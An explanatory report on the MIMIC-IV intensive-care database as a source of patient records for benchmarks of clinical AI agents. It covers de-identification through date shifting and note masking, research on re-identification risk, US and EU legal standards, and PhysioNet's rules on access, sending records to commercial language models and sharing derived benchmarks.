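# MIMIC-IV as a source of patient records for testing clinical AI: privacy and realism

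## What MIMIC-IV is and how benchmarks draw on it

MIMIC-IV, the fourth Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a large database of patient records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which produces it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The data come from the hospital's electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files that hold patients' diagnoses, tests, drugs and notes. The hospital and MIT remove names and other identifying details before release (de-identification), and anyone who wants the data must first take a course in human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement. PhysioNet, a research data repository, distributes the database. *From PhysioNet to foundation models* recounts that teams at Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston University and MIT launched PhysioNet in 1999 with US government money.

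Researchers use the database heavily. Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC-IV*, counted 1,150 research articles from 2021 to 2024 in a single citation index, with death, sepsis and kidney injury among the most common subjects. Testing AI on the records is a more recent use, and it is more vulnerable to errors in individual charts. An error in one chart usually has little effect on a study of 50,000 patients, but it can invalidate a test case built from that chart.

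### Versions and patient numbers

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), the paper most studies cite for the database, describes its earlier versions. The first MIMIC held signals from bedside monitors for just over 90 patients, with demographic details that staff copied from paper. MIMIC-II drew on digital systems throughout, and MIMIC-III reached more than 40,000 patients in 2015. MIMIC-IV appeared on PhysioNet in August 2020. According to the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology's *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (2020), its main additions were a modular structure with links to chest X-rays, an approximate year for each admission, and new sources such as the electronic record of which drugs nurses actually gave.

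The current version is 3.1, from October 2024; PhysioNet (2026) still listed it on its front page in November 2026. It covers people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) between 2008 and 2022. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, give 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 ICU stays, the last belonging to 65,366 people. The patient total is easy to misread. Of those 364,627 people, 141,175 only ever visited the emergency department, which leaves 223,452 with at least one hospital stay. (The counts are for version 3.0, from July 2024. Version 3.1 mostly fixed bugs.)

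Papers quote other numbers, which are usually correct for the release they used. Version 2.2, released in January 2023 and described in the 2023 paper, has 299,712 patients, 431,231 hospitalisations and 73,181 ICU stays, with records up to 2019. The change log on the MIMIC website still wrongly lists it as the latest version. In November 2022, the makers removed 15,748 patients' records from the public files to keep as an internal test set, so outside tests can't use them.

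### What the files hold

MIMIC-IV proper has two modules. The hospital module (*hosp*) comes from the hospital-wide record system and contains laboratory results, microbiology cultures, orders, prescriptions, drug administration and billing codes for diagnoses. The intensive care module (*icu*) comes from MetaVision, the bedside software in the ICUs, and contains the vital signs, infusions, fluid output and ventilation data that staff chart there.

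Emergency visits and free-text notes are separate PhysioNet projects that link to the other two. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) covers about 425,000 emergency stays from 2011 to 2019, with records of triage (the first assessment on arrival), later vital signs, drugs and diagnoses. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports from 237,427. A doctor writes the discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay, when the diagnosis is usually known, and records why the patient came, what the doctors found and did, and what should happen next.

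Test builders rely heavily on the discharge summaries, though there are relatively few of them. The summaries contain much of what a doctor would want to know at the start of a case (the patient's account of the illness, past conditions, the physical examination), which the tables either omit or cover in much less detail. Version 2.2 of both add-on projects dates from January 2023, before the admissions of 2020 to 2022 were added to the database. So a benchmark that takes its notes from that version has notes only from earlier years, even if it cites version 3.1 for everything else.

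An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. On 10 March 2015, Beth Israel Deaconess admits a 67-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Her blood potassium is 5.9 mmol/L (millimoles per litre), above the usual upper limit of about 5; a high level can disturb the heartbeat. She recovers and goes home. The hospital readmits her on 18 June, 100 days after the first admission.

Three identifiers hold her chart together:

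- *subject_id* stands for the person. She has one, and it appears on every row about her in every module.
- *hadm_id* stands for a hospital admission. She has two, one for March and one for June.
- *stay_id* stands for a stay in the emergency department or an ICU. If she went from the ICU to an ordinary ward and then back, the two ICU periods would carry different numbers.

In MIMIC-IV, a patient's potassium result is a row in the laboratory table with her *subject_id* on it. Her emergency visit is a row in another table, which also includes the *hadm_id* of the admission that followed, so a researcher can trace her from triage to ward to discharge summary. These identifiers are random integers that the makers assigned, unrelated to the hospital's own numbers. The makers also shift her dates, so the published files don't show the real day or year of her visit.

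### Why test builders want real charts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with reference answers and a scoring rule, which lets developers compare AI systems on equal terms. For years the standard medical benchmarks were multiple-choice examination questions, each with a paragraph containing every relevant fact and four or five possible answers. Newer benchmarks test AI agents, which are systems, usually built around a large language model, that work in steps. An agent takes an action, such as querying a database or ordering a blood test, reads the result and decides what to do next.

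An agent that will work in a hospital has to cope with the untidy charts that hospitals keep. Johnson and colleagues (2023) call routine clinical data "sporadic and noisy", because the people who record it are also caring for patients. The timing of observations is irregular. Emergency staff take vital signs every one to four hours, according to MIMIC's *The vitalsign table*, and triage observations have no timestamp, according to *The triage table*.

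Gaps in the records have several causes. Nurses at Beth Israel Deaconess began scanning each drug at the bedside between 2014 and 2016, depending on the ward, so the invented patient's March 2015 chart might list a prescription without showing whether anyone gave her the drug. In the emergency data, even the placing of a breathing tube is often hard to find. The dataset's makers introduced other gaps when they converted typed triage entries into numbers for de-identification, because a few entries would not convert and became blanks.

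MIMIC-IV also contains errors. Its makers deliberately did not clean the main modules, and they warn of implausible values. They lightly cleaned the emergency data, removing duplicates and any observation dated more than a year from the visit. Such dates were usually typing mistakes.

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct measurement of how much this affects AI agents. It contains 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV 3.1. Both questions in a pair have the same clinical aim, but only one has an answer in the database. The other fails on a single condition, because a record is missing, a value is absent or contradicts the question, or events did not happen in the order the question assumes. The agent should respond to the unanswerable question by returning nothing and showing why. Seven larger models averaged 62.2% success on the answerable questions and 37.9%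 on the unanswerable ones.

In one of their examples, the agent had to find the first insulin dose given after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L (insulin lowers potassium). It answered 10 units at 09:00, but the potassium did not exceed 6.0 until 10:00, and the patient received no insulin after that. The same question also has no answer for the 67-year-old if her highest reading was 5.9, but an agent that didn't check carefully could easily give one.

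Those percentages have two limitations. Weak models pull the average down, with one scoring only 16.7% even on answerable questions, but the drop is just as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the seven on both kinds of question, which fell from 83.4% to 58.4%. The more important limitation here is that Qiao and colleagues put the flaw in the question and left the database alone. They therefore measured whether agents notice that evidence is lacking, but not whether they would notice a potassium value that had been entered incorrectly.

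Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) argue in *Synthetic Hospital* that real charts are a seriously flawed basis for testing because they record only what clinicians wrote down. When a model's answer disagrees with the chart, it can be impossible to tell which is wrong. They add that privacy law, ethics review and data use agreements keep real records out of any fully open benchmark. Both objections seem right, and how test builders respond depends on how much of the real patient's data they decide to keep.

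### Three kinds of test patient

Some benchmarks replay a real admission, hiding the outcome and releasing the rest of the record piece by piece as the agent asks for it. MIMIC-CDM, which Paul Hager and colleagues published in 2024, established this design with 2,400 patients who had acute abdominal pain from one of four causes: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The agent starts with the patient's history, then requests examinations, blood tests and scans, and receives the results from the file. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that MIMIC-CDM keeps only the first value of each laboratory test, to imitate the early hours of an admission. The invented patient's 5.9 would therefore be kept if it was her first reading, but dropped if it was a later one taken after treatment.

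*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) expanded the design to 10,000 admissions and 19 diagnoses. Its agent must request a specific examination or test, such as an abdominal examination or a troponin test (a blood test for heart damage), whereas the MIMIC-CDM tools return all the examination notes at once. If the hospital never ran the test, the agent is told that the laboratory cannot perform it. The larger models tested reached the right diagnosis in 82% to 88% of cases, and a very small one in 51.3%. But a clinician had first picked conditions that the available tools could diagnose, and filters then kept only admissions with enough evidence on file, such as an electrocardiogram for a heart attack. This selection removed the worst gaps in the records, and such gaps are a reason to test on real charts.

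**A synthetic patient derived from MIMIC-IV.** The builder starts from a real record and has a model add new material, which may be only a small part of the result. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PhysAssistBench, in which the AI assists a doctor over four turns of conversation. The AI can query the patient's chart, which is unchanged from MIMIC-IV, or ask the patient about her symptoms and whether she takes her tablets. MIMIC-IV's tables contain no such conversation, so the pipeline generates her answers beforehand from the records of the same admission. The answers are fixed, and every model tested receives the same ones. If a chart cannot support a scenario, the builders discard the case rather than alter the chart.

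Other benchmarks give the model a larger role. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses 320 cases from MIMIC-IV and its notes. A simulator (a model that generates the patient's answers during the test) plays a patient who is about to go home, with an assigned personality and level of health literacy. According to *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), PatientSim combines 170 clinical profiles from MIMIC with 37 personas that vary in language skill, memory and confusion. The model's role is largest when a generator trained on MIMIC-IV writes the entire record of a fictional patient.

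Park and colleagues made the 1,268 patients of Synthetic Hospital without real patient records, using public teaching material, mostly questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. A language model extracts the diagnoses and findings from each question, and a program joins questions that could plausibly concern the same person. For example, it combined three questions about men aged 52, 58 and 58, all with type 2 diabetes and acute kidney injury, into one 58-year-old with a perforated appendix, a diabetic crisis eight months later and respiratory failure in month sixteen. A model writes the chart only after these facts are set, so the builders know the right answers without relying on what a clinician documented. However, the chart can be messy only in ways the questions and the pipeline allow.

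Even benchmarks built on simulated patients may use MIMIC-IV as an outside check. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) has 18,000 tasks on 225 patients from Synthea, a program that simulates patient histories, and its outside check used 74 real patients from a small open sample of MIMIC-IV. The check had to leave out questions about diagnoses because the real records lacked the verification status of each diagnosis, which the scoring rules required.

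| Kind of test patient | Benchmark | Built by | Size | What comes from a real patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real record, replayed | MIMIC-Note-Extract benchmark | Schwethelm and colleagues | 10,000 admissions, 19 diagnoses | The history and every test result |
| Synthetic patient derived from MIMIC-IV | PhysAssistBench | Du and colleagues | 324 conversations, 1,296 turns | The chart, but not the patient's spoken answers |
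| Patient built without a real record | Synthetic Hospital | Park and colleagues | 1,268 patients, 5,602 encounters | Nothing |

PhysAssistBench is a borderline case, since its chart is as real as a replayed one and only the voice is synthetic. The distinction still matters for two questions that arise whenever a chart like the 67-year-old's is used as test material. The first is whether the record can expose her, either because someone who knows a little about her could pick her out or because a model trained on her chart could reveal her details. The second is whether the test resembles the care she received closely enough that a good score is some evidence of how the AI would do on a ward. Privacy and realism conflict here, because the 100 days between her two admissions, the 5.9 and her doctor's own wording make her a convincing patient but could also identify her.

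## How MIMIC-IV is de-identified, and what can still identify a patient

The hospital's copy of the 67-year-old's chart includes her name, address, telephone number and date of birth. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 protects identifiable health information like this, but the protection ends once the hospital has de-identified the record. MIMIC-IV follows HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, which requires removing eighteen types of identifier.

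The list covers names, places smaller than a state, dates more precise than a year, and ages over 89. It also covers contact details and web addresses; social security, medical record, insurance, account and licence numbers; vehicle and device serial numbers; fingerprints and other biometrics; and full-face photographs. The last item is any other unique number, characteristic or code.

### Numbers, coded fields and ages

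MIMIC-IV replaces the hospital's patient numbers with random integers. Johnson and colleagues drew new integers for MIMIC-IV, so a patient who was in intensive care in 2010 and appears in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV has a different *subject_id* in each, and nobody can use it to link the two charts.

An automated test confirms that every distinct value in coded fields, such as drug names and test names, is on an allow list of values that a person has checked. This is safer than searching for names, because the test catches any value not on the list, even one nobody foresaw. The makers also merged race categories into broader groups. According to MIMIC's list of changes since MIMIC-III, they dropped date of birth and religion. They left out anyone who was under 18 at the first visit or on a list of people who need extra protection.

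MIMIC-IV records the age of every patient over 89 as 91. MIMIC-III instead shifted these patients' dates of birth so that they appear to be over 300 years old (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The newer method is less likely to distort averages, but it gives a 90-year-old and a 101-year-old the same age. Dates of death stop one year after the last discharge, so a blank means only that the patient survived that year.

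### The date shift, worked through

Dates are harder to de-identify because clinicians need the order and spacing of events to make sense of a chart. Johnson and colleagues gave each patient a single random offset, in days, that moves all of that patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200. Suppose the 67-year-old's offset is 49,879 days.

| | Hospital's file | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| First admission | Tuesday 10 March 2015 | Saturday 2 October 2151 |
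| Second admission | Thursday 18 June 2015 | Monday 10 January 2152 |
| Time between them | 100 days | 100 days |
| Calendar year of the first | 2015 | 2014, 2015 or 2016 |
| Age at the first | 67 | 67 |

A 100-day interval in a patient's record is still exactly 100 days after her dates are shifted. The time of day doesn't change either, so a potassium sample taken at 14:20 is still recorded at 14:20, and a repeat taken four hours later is still recorded at 18:20. Her emergency visits, notes and chest X-rays all use the same offset, so her records still line up when a researcher joins them.

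MIMIC-IV gives the real year only as a range. The patients table lists one shifted year for her, 2151, and one three-year group, 2014 to 2016. Her second admission falls in the shifted year 2152, so under MIMIC's documentation users should move the range forward a year, to 2015 to 2017. Both ranges contain the real year. But a researcher who reads the shifted dates literally would think the admissions fell in different years and that she was 68 at the second, when she may still have been 67.

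The date shift in MIMIC-IV does not preserve the season or the day of the week. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) state this in *MIMIC-CXR* for the chest X-rays, whose dates are shifted by the same amount. MIMIC-III kept the weekday and the approximate season. Without the real weekday, researchers cannot use MIMIC-IV to study weekend staffing. The shifted dates could also mislead an AI under test. If a June admission is given a January date, for example, a model that takes the date at face value has some reason to suspect influenza.

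The shifted dates also can't be used to compare when different patients were in the hospital. Two people admitted in the shifted year 2130 may have arrived a decade apart. Nobody can work out from the public files which patients shared a ward, how crowded the emergency department was on a given night, or whether an infection passed from one bed to the next. A benchmark that tests whether an agent can look after ten patients at once can use ten real charts, but its designers have to invent how the stays overlap. The year groups are too coarse to help much. The latest, 2020 to 2022, combines patients from before the first COVID-19 vaccines with patients from well after.

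### Masking the notes

De-identification most often fails in free text, because a name can appear anywhere in a sentence. MIMIC-IV's developers ran two programs over the notes, one that applies rules and dictionaries and one neural network trained to spot identifiers. They replaced any word that either program flagged with three underscores. An invented line such as "Mrs Alvarez came from Quincy on 9 March" would become "Mrs ___ came from ___ on ___", and the reader would have to guess which blank was a town and which a date.

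Using both programs makes sense, because trained models can fail badly on unfamiliar notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model, trained on a standard set of annotated records, that found 39% of the names in PhysioNet's nursing notes, where dictionary tools found 97%. The price is that the notes also lose whatever either program flags by mistake. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* gives an idea of the scale. A system trained specially for MIMIC discharge notes caught 97.1% of the identifiers, and 96.3% of what it flagged really was one. (That was a different system from the one behind MIMIC-IV.)

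For MIMIC-IV's own masking, Johnson and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.9%, meaning that the programs caught 999 of every 1,000 identifiers. The figure applies only to radiology reports. It matches a test in the MIMIC-CXR paper, where the team marked up 2,238 reports by hand and found 9,778 identifying words. The masking, which was rule-based in that test, missed eight of them:

- three doctors' names that are also ordinary English words, such as Rose
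- one misspelled doctor's name
- two dates with typing errors
- two sets of doctors' initials

None of these was a patient's name, and HIPAA does not require the removal of doctors' names. At the same rate, the 2.3 million radiology reports in MIMIC-IV-Note would still contain about 8,300 identifying words, most of them presumably of this fairly harmless kind.

There is no such figure for the discharge summaries, which are longer and more personal, and which test builders rely on most. The makers report only that a manual review found no identifiers. This is only partly reassuring, because people often miss identifiers. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, which describes the 2008 program behind MIMIC-IV's rule-based step, found that a single human reader caught 81% of the identifiers in nursing notes on average, while the program caught 96.7%.

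In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators mark every identifier in 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, then ran large language models over the same notes. The models flagged 414 identifiers that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and judged them all to be real. Most were local terms, such as the hospital's abbreviation. The 49 came from the ten notes with the largest disagreement, so the annotators probably missed more identifiers there than usual.

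Some leftover identifiers matter less in MIMIC-IV. The source hospital is publicly known, so a missed "BIDMC" reveals nothing new, but the name of a small nursing home could help identify a patient.

According to the 2023 paper, the makers also removed the Social History and Discharge Instructions sections from the discharge summaries, because they carried a higher risk of re-identification and held social and logistical information "irrelevant for medical care". (PhysioNet's page for the notes still mentions discharge instructions as part of a summary, which doesn't quite match.) The privacy argument is sound, but the claim of irrelevance is hard to accept. Whether the 67-year-old can safely go home with a potassium problem depends partly on whether she lives alone, drinks, or has someone to cook for her. Test builders who want those facts must usually invent them.

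### Why a chart without a name can still point to someone

Removing names keeps a reader from recognising a patient at a glance, but it does little to stop someone who already knows something about her from searching for the matching chart. Privacy researchers call this a linkage attack. It relies on quasi-identifiers, which are details that many people share individually but few share in combination. The best-known result is Latanya Sweeney's finding in 2000 that sex, date of birth and postal code together single out about 87% of Americans. *A Review of Anonymization for Healthcare Data* (2021) recounts how Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by combining a voter list with an insurance dataset that had no names in it.

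Medical facts can also identify a patient. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of discharge data from Washington State that listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. Using news reports about 81 named patients, the study matched 35 of them to a single record. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) found that many patients in a 10% sample of billing records had a unique combination of year of birth and dates on which they had given birth. Making the data coarser reduced the risk only gradually and made the data substantially less useful.

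*Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015) stresses the difference between a unique record and an identified one. Identifying the patient also requires an outside source with a name attached. In the paper's example, nearly 75% of the patients in one version of a discharge dataset were unique if an attacker knew three sets of facts about them. In a version with some values blanked out, the worst case was 0.26%.

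MIMIC-IV sits somewhere between those two. It withholds the date of birth, postal code and real dates, which the older attacks mostly relied on. It keeps the patient's sex, approximate age, hospital, full list of diagnoses and the exact time between events. Many women of 67 came to Beth Israel Deaconess with abdominal pain between 2014 and 2016, but far fewer came back exactly 100 days later. Anyone who knows both of a patient's admission dates, such as a relative or an insurer, can work out that interval. A rare disease would narrow the search further. The makers can't blur the intervals or the diagnoses without spoiling the records for research.

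Images could also reveal a patient's identity. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that neural networks can determine whether two chest X-rays taken years apart belong to the same person. If a patient has one image in MIMIC-CXR and another in a less carefully de-identified archive, someone could in principle match the two and link the patient to the rest of their MIMIC-IV chart.

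### What re-identification studies have measured

No published study appears to have measured how many patients in MIMIC-IV can be re-identified. One reason is that the data use agreement forbids attempts. Another is that outsiders could not check their matches, because only the hospital knows who the patients are. The closest evidence is a reconstruction attack that the 2021 review demonstrated on an anonymised version of MIMIC-III. Any other evidence has to come from other hospitals' records.

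In the most relevant experiment, *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at New York University used Philter, a widely used rule-based tool, to mask 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone. They trained a small language model to guess six facts from the masked text: the patient's sex, neighbourhood, type of insurance, whether the home area was richer or poorer, and the month and year of the note. They then found everyone in the patient list who fitted the guesses and calculated the chance that a random pick from that group would be the right person.

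At the attacker's best setting, the chance was 0.34%, or about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients held back for the test. Guessing the most common value for every fact gave at most 0.0091%, so the model did about 37 times better.

Another result from Jiang and colleagues is more worrying. They scored how well a model could tell which part of the city a patient lived in, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 82.78 on the original notes and 78.35 on the masked ones, so masking hid very little of the information about where people lived. They also emphasise the score from diagnosis alone, which they treat as a leak of identity. But that score was 58.57, not far above guessing, and knowing a patient's neighbourhood is far from knowing who they are.

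Some of the assumptions behind the 0.34% raise the estimate, and others lower it. The attacker learned from masked notes from the same hospital with the true answers attached, and had a complete list of the patients. Few real attackers would have either. But the attacker also made only one random pick from the matching group and used no outside information to narrow it down. Jiang and colleagues expect the real risk to be higher, which seems right for a well-placed insider but doubtful for anyone else.

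They also extrapolate their rate to MIMIC-IV and get roughly 170 patients. This estimate uses too small a base, the about 51,000 patients with an ICU stay in version 2.2. The attack works on notes, and 145,915 patients have a discharge summary, so the same rate would give about 500. Neither number is very reliable, because MIMIC-IV comes from a different city and uses different masking, and its tables contain some of the facts that the NYU model had to guess.

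In an earlier study, *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) got a much higher rate. They trained a model to match masked notes on heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to patient profiles. Even after the strongest of three masking tools had removed everything it flagged, the model picked the right patient from a database of several thousand for 9% of notes. But the team had deliberately chosen notes full of identifying details, because the model did poorly on notes picked without regard to content, and the pool of candidates was small. The 9% is best read as what can happen with notes that are unusually easy to match.

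Both teams used language models with little more than 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so neither result shows what a frontier model with web access could do. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), which covers de-anonymisation in general rather than in medicine, argues that older attacks needed expertise and a lot of manual work, and that language-model agents reduce the need for both. If so, the main change since the governor's case is that more people could attempt re-identification. Rates measured in 2024 or early 2026 may already be out of date.

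In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, Lison and Anderson (2025) tried masking more than names. Their method finds phrases that occur in too few documents and has a language model reword them until the text can no longer be traced to its source. It worked on court cases and Wikipedia biographies. The threat they address is narrower than Jiang's because the attacker must be able to search the original documents, which for MIMIC-IV means someone inside the hospital.

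Rewording a doctor's note to hide the patient's identity can also change its medical content, which isn't a concern when rewording a biography. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), clinical experts checked an existing automatic measure of how much medical information de-identification destroys, and the measure performed poorly. A hospital that reworded its notes would therefore struggle to tell whether it had changed their medical content.

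### Three legal tests

"De-identified" and "anonymous" are legal terms, and a chart can satisfy one and fail the other.

Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove eighteen types of identifier and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Erosion of Anonymity* explains. It doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk of re-identification. The US government's 2012 guidance adds that knowing about published re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge, so a result like the one from NYU doesn't change MIMIC-IV's status. In some respects MIMIC-IV's makers went further than the rule requires. For example, they withheld the real year of each admission, which Safe Harbor would have let them publish.

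The scope of the catch-all category is less settled. Palacios and colleagues read it broadly, counting a hospital's private abbreviations as identifiers. They also point out that a named specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify a child with cancer. On that reading, a tool that looks only for the listed items is not enough to de-identify a record.

*Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) explains that under HIPAA's other route, expert determination, a qualified expert assesses the risk of re-identification directly and certifies, by whatever method, that it is very small. An expert might let a hospital keep real seasons if the data were otherwise coarse, or might insist on removing a rare diagnosis that Safe Harbor allows. The law sets no numerical threshold, so the expert would have to decide whether a figure like 0.34%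 is small enough.

European Union law sets a stricter test. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means "reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and available technology. Data that someone could trace back to a person using separately held information are pseudonymised, and the regulation still applies to them. In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, European regulators ask whether someone can still single out an individual, link records about the same individual, or infer something about them. A *subject_id* allows the first two by design, because without it researchers could not follow a patient through the database.

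On the strict reading, MIMIC-IV is probably pseudonymised rather than anonymous. Beth Israel Deaconess still has the original charts. The dataset's makers have promised to keep the same 15,748 held-out patients out of future releases, which suggests that they can still recognise them.

The position of a European laboratory that downloads the files is less clear. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that whether pseudonymised data are personal data for a given recipient depends on whether that recipient could reasonably identify the person. For the 67-year-old's chart, the answer depends on how easily someone outside the hospital could identify her, which nobody has measured.

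## The rules on access, commercial models and sharing derived benchmarks

US privacy law stops covering a patient's chart once the hospital has de-identified it, though European law may still apply. The contract that researchers sign with PhysioNet covers the chart in either case.

### Getting access

Getting the data takes three steps. Researchers first take a course on human-subjects research and HIPAA, usually from CITI, a provider of online ethics training. They then apply to PhysioNet for credentialed status, attaching the full training report, since the certificate alone isn't enough. Applicants can't list themselves as a reference, and students and postdocs list their supervisor. Finally, researchers sign a separate data use agreement for each dataset. A patient's tables, notes and emergency visits are in three different datasets, so using all of them requires three agreements.

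Casual users must meet the same access requirements as everyone else. For example, participants in a university hackathon in May 2026 needed the same training, credentials and signatures, according to Georgia Tech's *CoE and BME co-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Makerspace Hackathon* (2026). Approval normally takes several business days, but PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) includes a June warning of significant delays after staffing changes.

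Some researchers may be unable to access MIMIC-IV. In July 2025, to comply with a US Justice Department rule on transfers of sensitive personal data, PhysioNet began blocking "certain controlled-access datasets" for people who connect from, or have affiliations in, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It did not name the datasets, so it is unclear whether MIMIC-IV is one of them. EHR-RobustGym, by Qiao and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Ant Group in China, used MIMIC-IV version 3.1, but that version came out nine months before the block, so they could have downloaded it before then.

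### What the signer promises

Version 1.5.0 of PhysioNet's agreement has ten clauses. Signers promise not to try to identify any person or institution in the data, to keep the files secure, to use them only for lawful scientific research, and not to share access "with anyone else", including colleagues, who need their own credentials. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the signer's duties continue.

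Signers must also promptly report anything they find that might identify someone, giving its exact location. For example, if the masking programs had missed the name of a small nursing home in the 67-year-old's discharge summary, a researcher who noticed it would have to email PhysioNet. These reports are an important check on the masking of discharge summaries, since nobody has published an error rate for it.

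Another clause requires anyone who openly publishes results to put the code in an open repository. This clause and the ban on sharing access are why benchmarks usually keep their code on GitHub and their patient data on PhysioNet.

### Two notices on language models

A commercial language model normally runs on computers that its maker or a cloud company controls. Testing one on MIMIC-IV therefore means sending records out through an API, the connection a program uses to call another company's service. The agreement does not mention APIs or AI, but PhysioNet has interpreted it in two notices. Both treat sending records through an API as sharing access with a third party, and both allow it under certain conditions.

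PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) is dated 18 April, but PhysioNet must have edited it later, because it recommends Gemini, which Google had not announced by then. It rules out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API and suggests four alternatives: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon Bedrock, Gemini through Google's Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), dated 24 September, has no such list.

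| | April 2023 notice | September 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Credentialed data such as MIMIC-IV | Credentialed and restricted data, and their derivatives |
| Preferred option | One of four named cloud services | A model on machines the researcher controls |
| Storage of records by the service | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Training on the records | PhysioNet describes the services' policies | The researcher verifies that there is none |
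| Human review | Opt-out form for Azure | The researcher verifies that there is none |
| Endorsement of services | Four suggested | None |

The most important change is the rule on storage. A company can promise not to train on customers' data and still store it temporarily, for example to check for abuse. PhysioNet warns that many services do this by default, and that even one advertising "zero data retention" may still retain data through internal logging or caching. Researchers who can't fully verify what a service does with the data should not use that service.

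Taken literally, that standard is very hard to meet, because a customer can't inspect a cloud company's logs. In practice, verification probably means reading the contract, changing the settings and checking back when the terms change. The notice still makes the researcher clearly responsible, whereas the 2023 list let people assume PhysioNet had done the checking.

PhysioNet had posted nothing further on language models by 21 November 2026, so the 2025 rules still apply. A researcher who found only the older notice could reasonably mistake it for current policy and conclude that using Claude on its default settings was allowed.

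### Sharing what researchers make from the data

Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (April 2024), developers should treat anything derived from the database as containing sensitive information. If they share it, they should do so on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source. A project with MIMIC in its name should add "Ext", for "extracted" or "extended".

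The guidelines apply to models as well as datasets, because a model can retain details of the records it trained on. Qiao and colleagues trained four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 in EHR-RobustGym. Their best method raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score from 12.1% to 70.4% on answerable questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on unanswerable ones, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital might well want to use that model, but under the guidelines its developers should share it only with credentialed users.

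Several benchmarks derived from MIMIC-IV are available only to credentialed users. *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024) contains the abdominal-pain cases of MIMIC-CDM. *MIMIC-IV-Ext-MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models extract medical concepts. MIMIC-IV-Ext-CPT, which PhysioNet published in November 2026, tests how well they assign procedure codes to clinical text.

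EHR-RobustGym could have a smaller release because its questions are answered from the unmodified database. A team with its own copy of MIMIC-IV 3.1 would need only the questions and reference queries, and could recompute the answers. But many of the questions describe events in a particular patient's chart, so they are still derived data.

Stinard (2026) took the more open approach with *ClinicalBench*, a benchmark of 400 questions on 43 MIMIC-IV patients. The questions test whether a system can, for example, tell a disease the patient has from one the doctor ruled out. Stinard describes the benchmark and its evaluation files as public, but repeating the main experiment still requires the patients' notes, which only PhysioNet can supply.

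Publishing the questions and answers without the notes relies on a loose reading of the guidelines, which make no exception for small extracts. The privacy risk is probably low, since a single fact, such as a condition that had resolved by the second admission, identifies almost nobody. But each patient has about nine questions, and if the files show which questions share a patient, the combined facts match far fewer people.

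Openness also makes mistakes easier to find. Stinard's audit of 120 questions found that 56% of the automatically generated reference answers were defective. A separate check found eight items that attributed a relative's illness to the patient. Anyone can search a public file for suspicious answers, but confirming that an illness was a relative's requires the notes.

### What PhysAssistBench releases

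Du and colleagues set different terms for different parts of PhysAssistBench:

- The code is on GitHub under an open licence.
- The session files, which contain patient data and keep each patient's *subject_id*, go only to people with an active MIMIC-IV agreement.
- The tested models' answers and scores are open to everyone, on the grounds that they contain no patient-level data.

Access to the session files is restricted partly because an unusual combination of diseases in a discharge summary could help someone identify the patient. The sessions also may not be used to train the models under test.

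The last item on the list is wrong. Answers earn points for quoting the patient's own results, so a good answer has to contain them. In one session that the paper prints in full, the model has to state that a 51-year-old man's potassium is 5.2. The other printed session concerns a patient with HIV, diabetes and kidney disease. Neither patient is identifiable from those details alone, but under PhysioNet's guidelines a complete file of answers for 293 patients looks like a derived dataset and should have the same access restrictions as the sessions.

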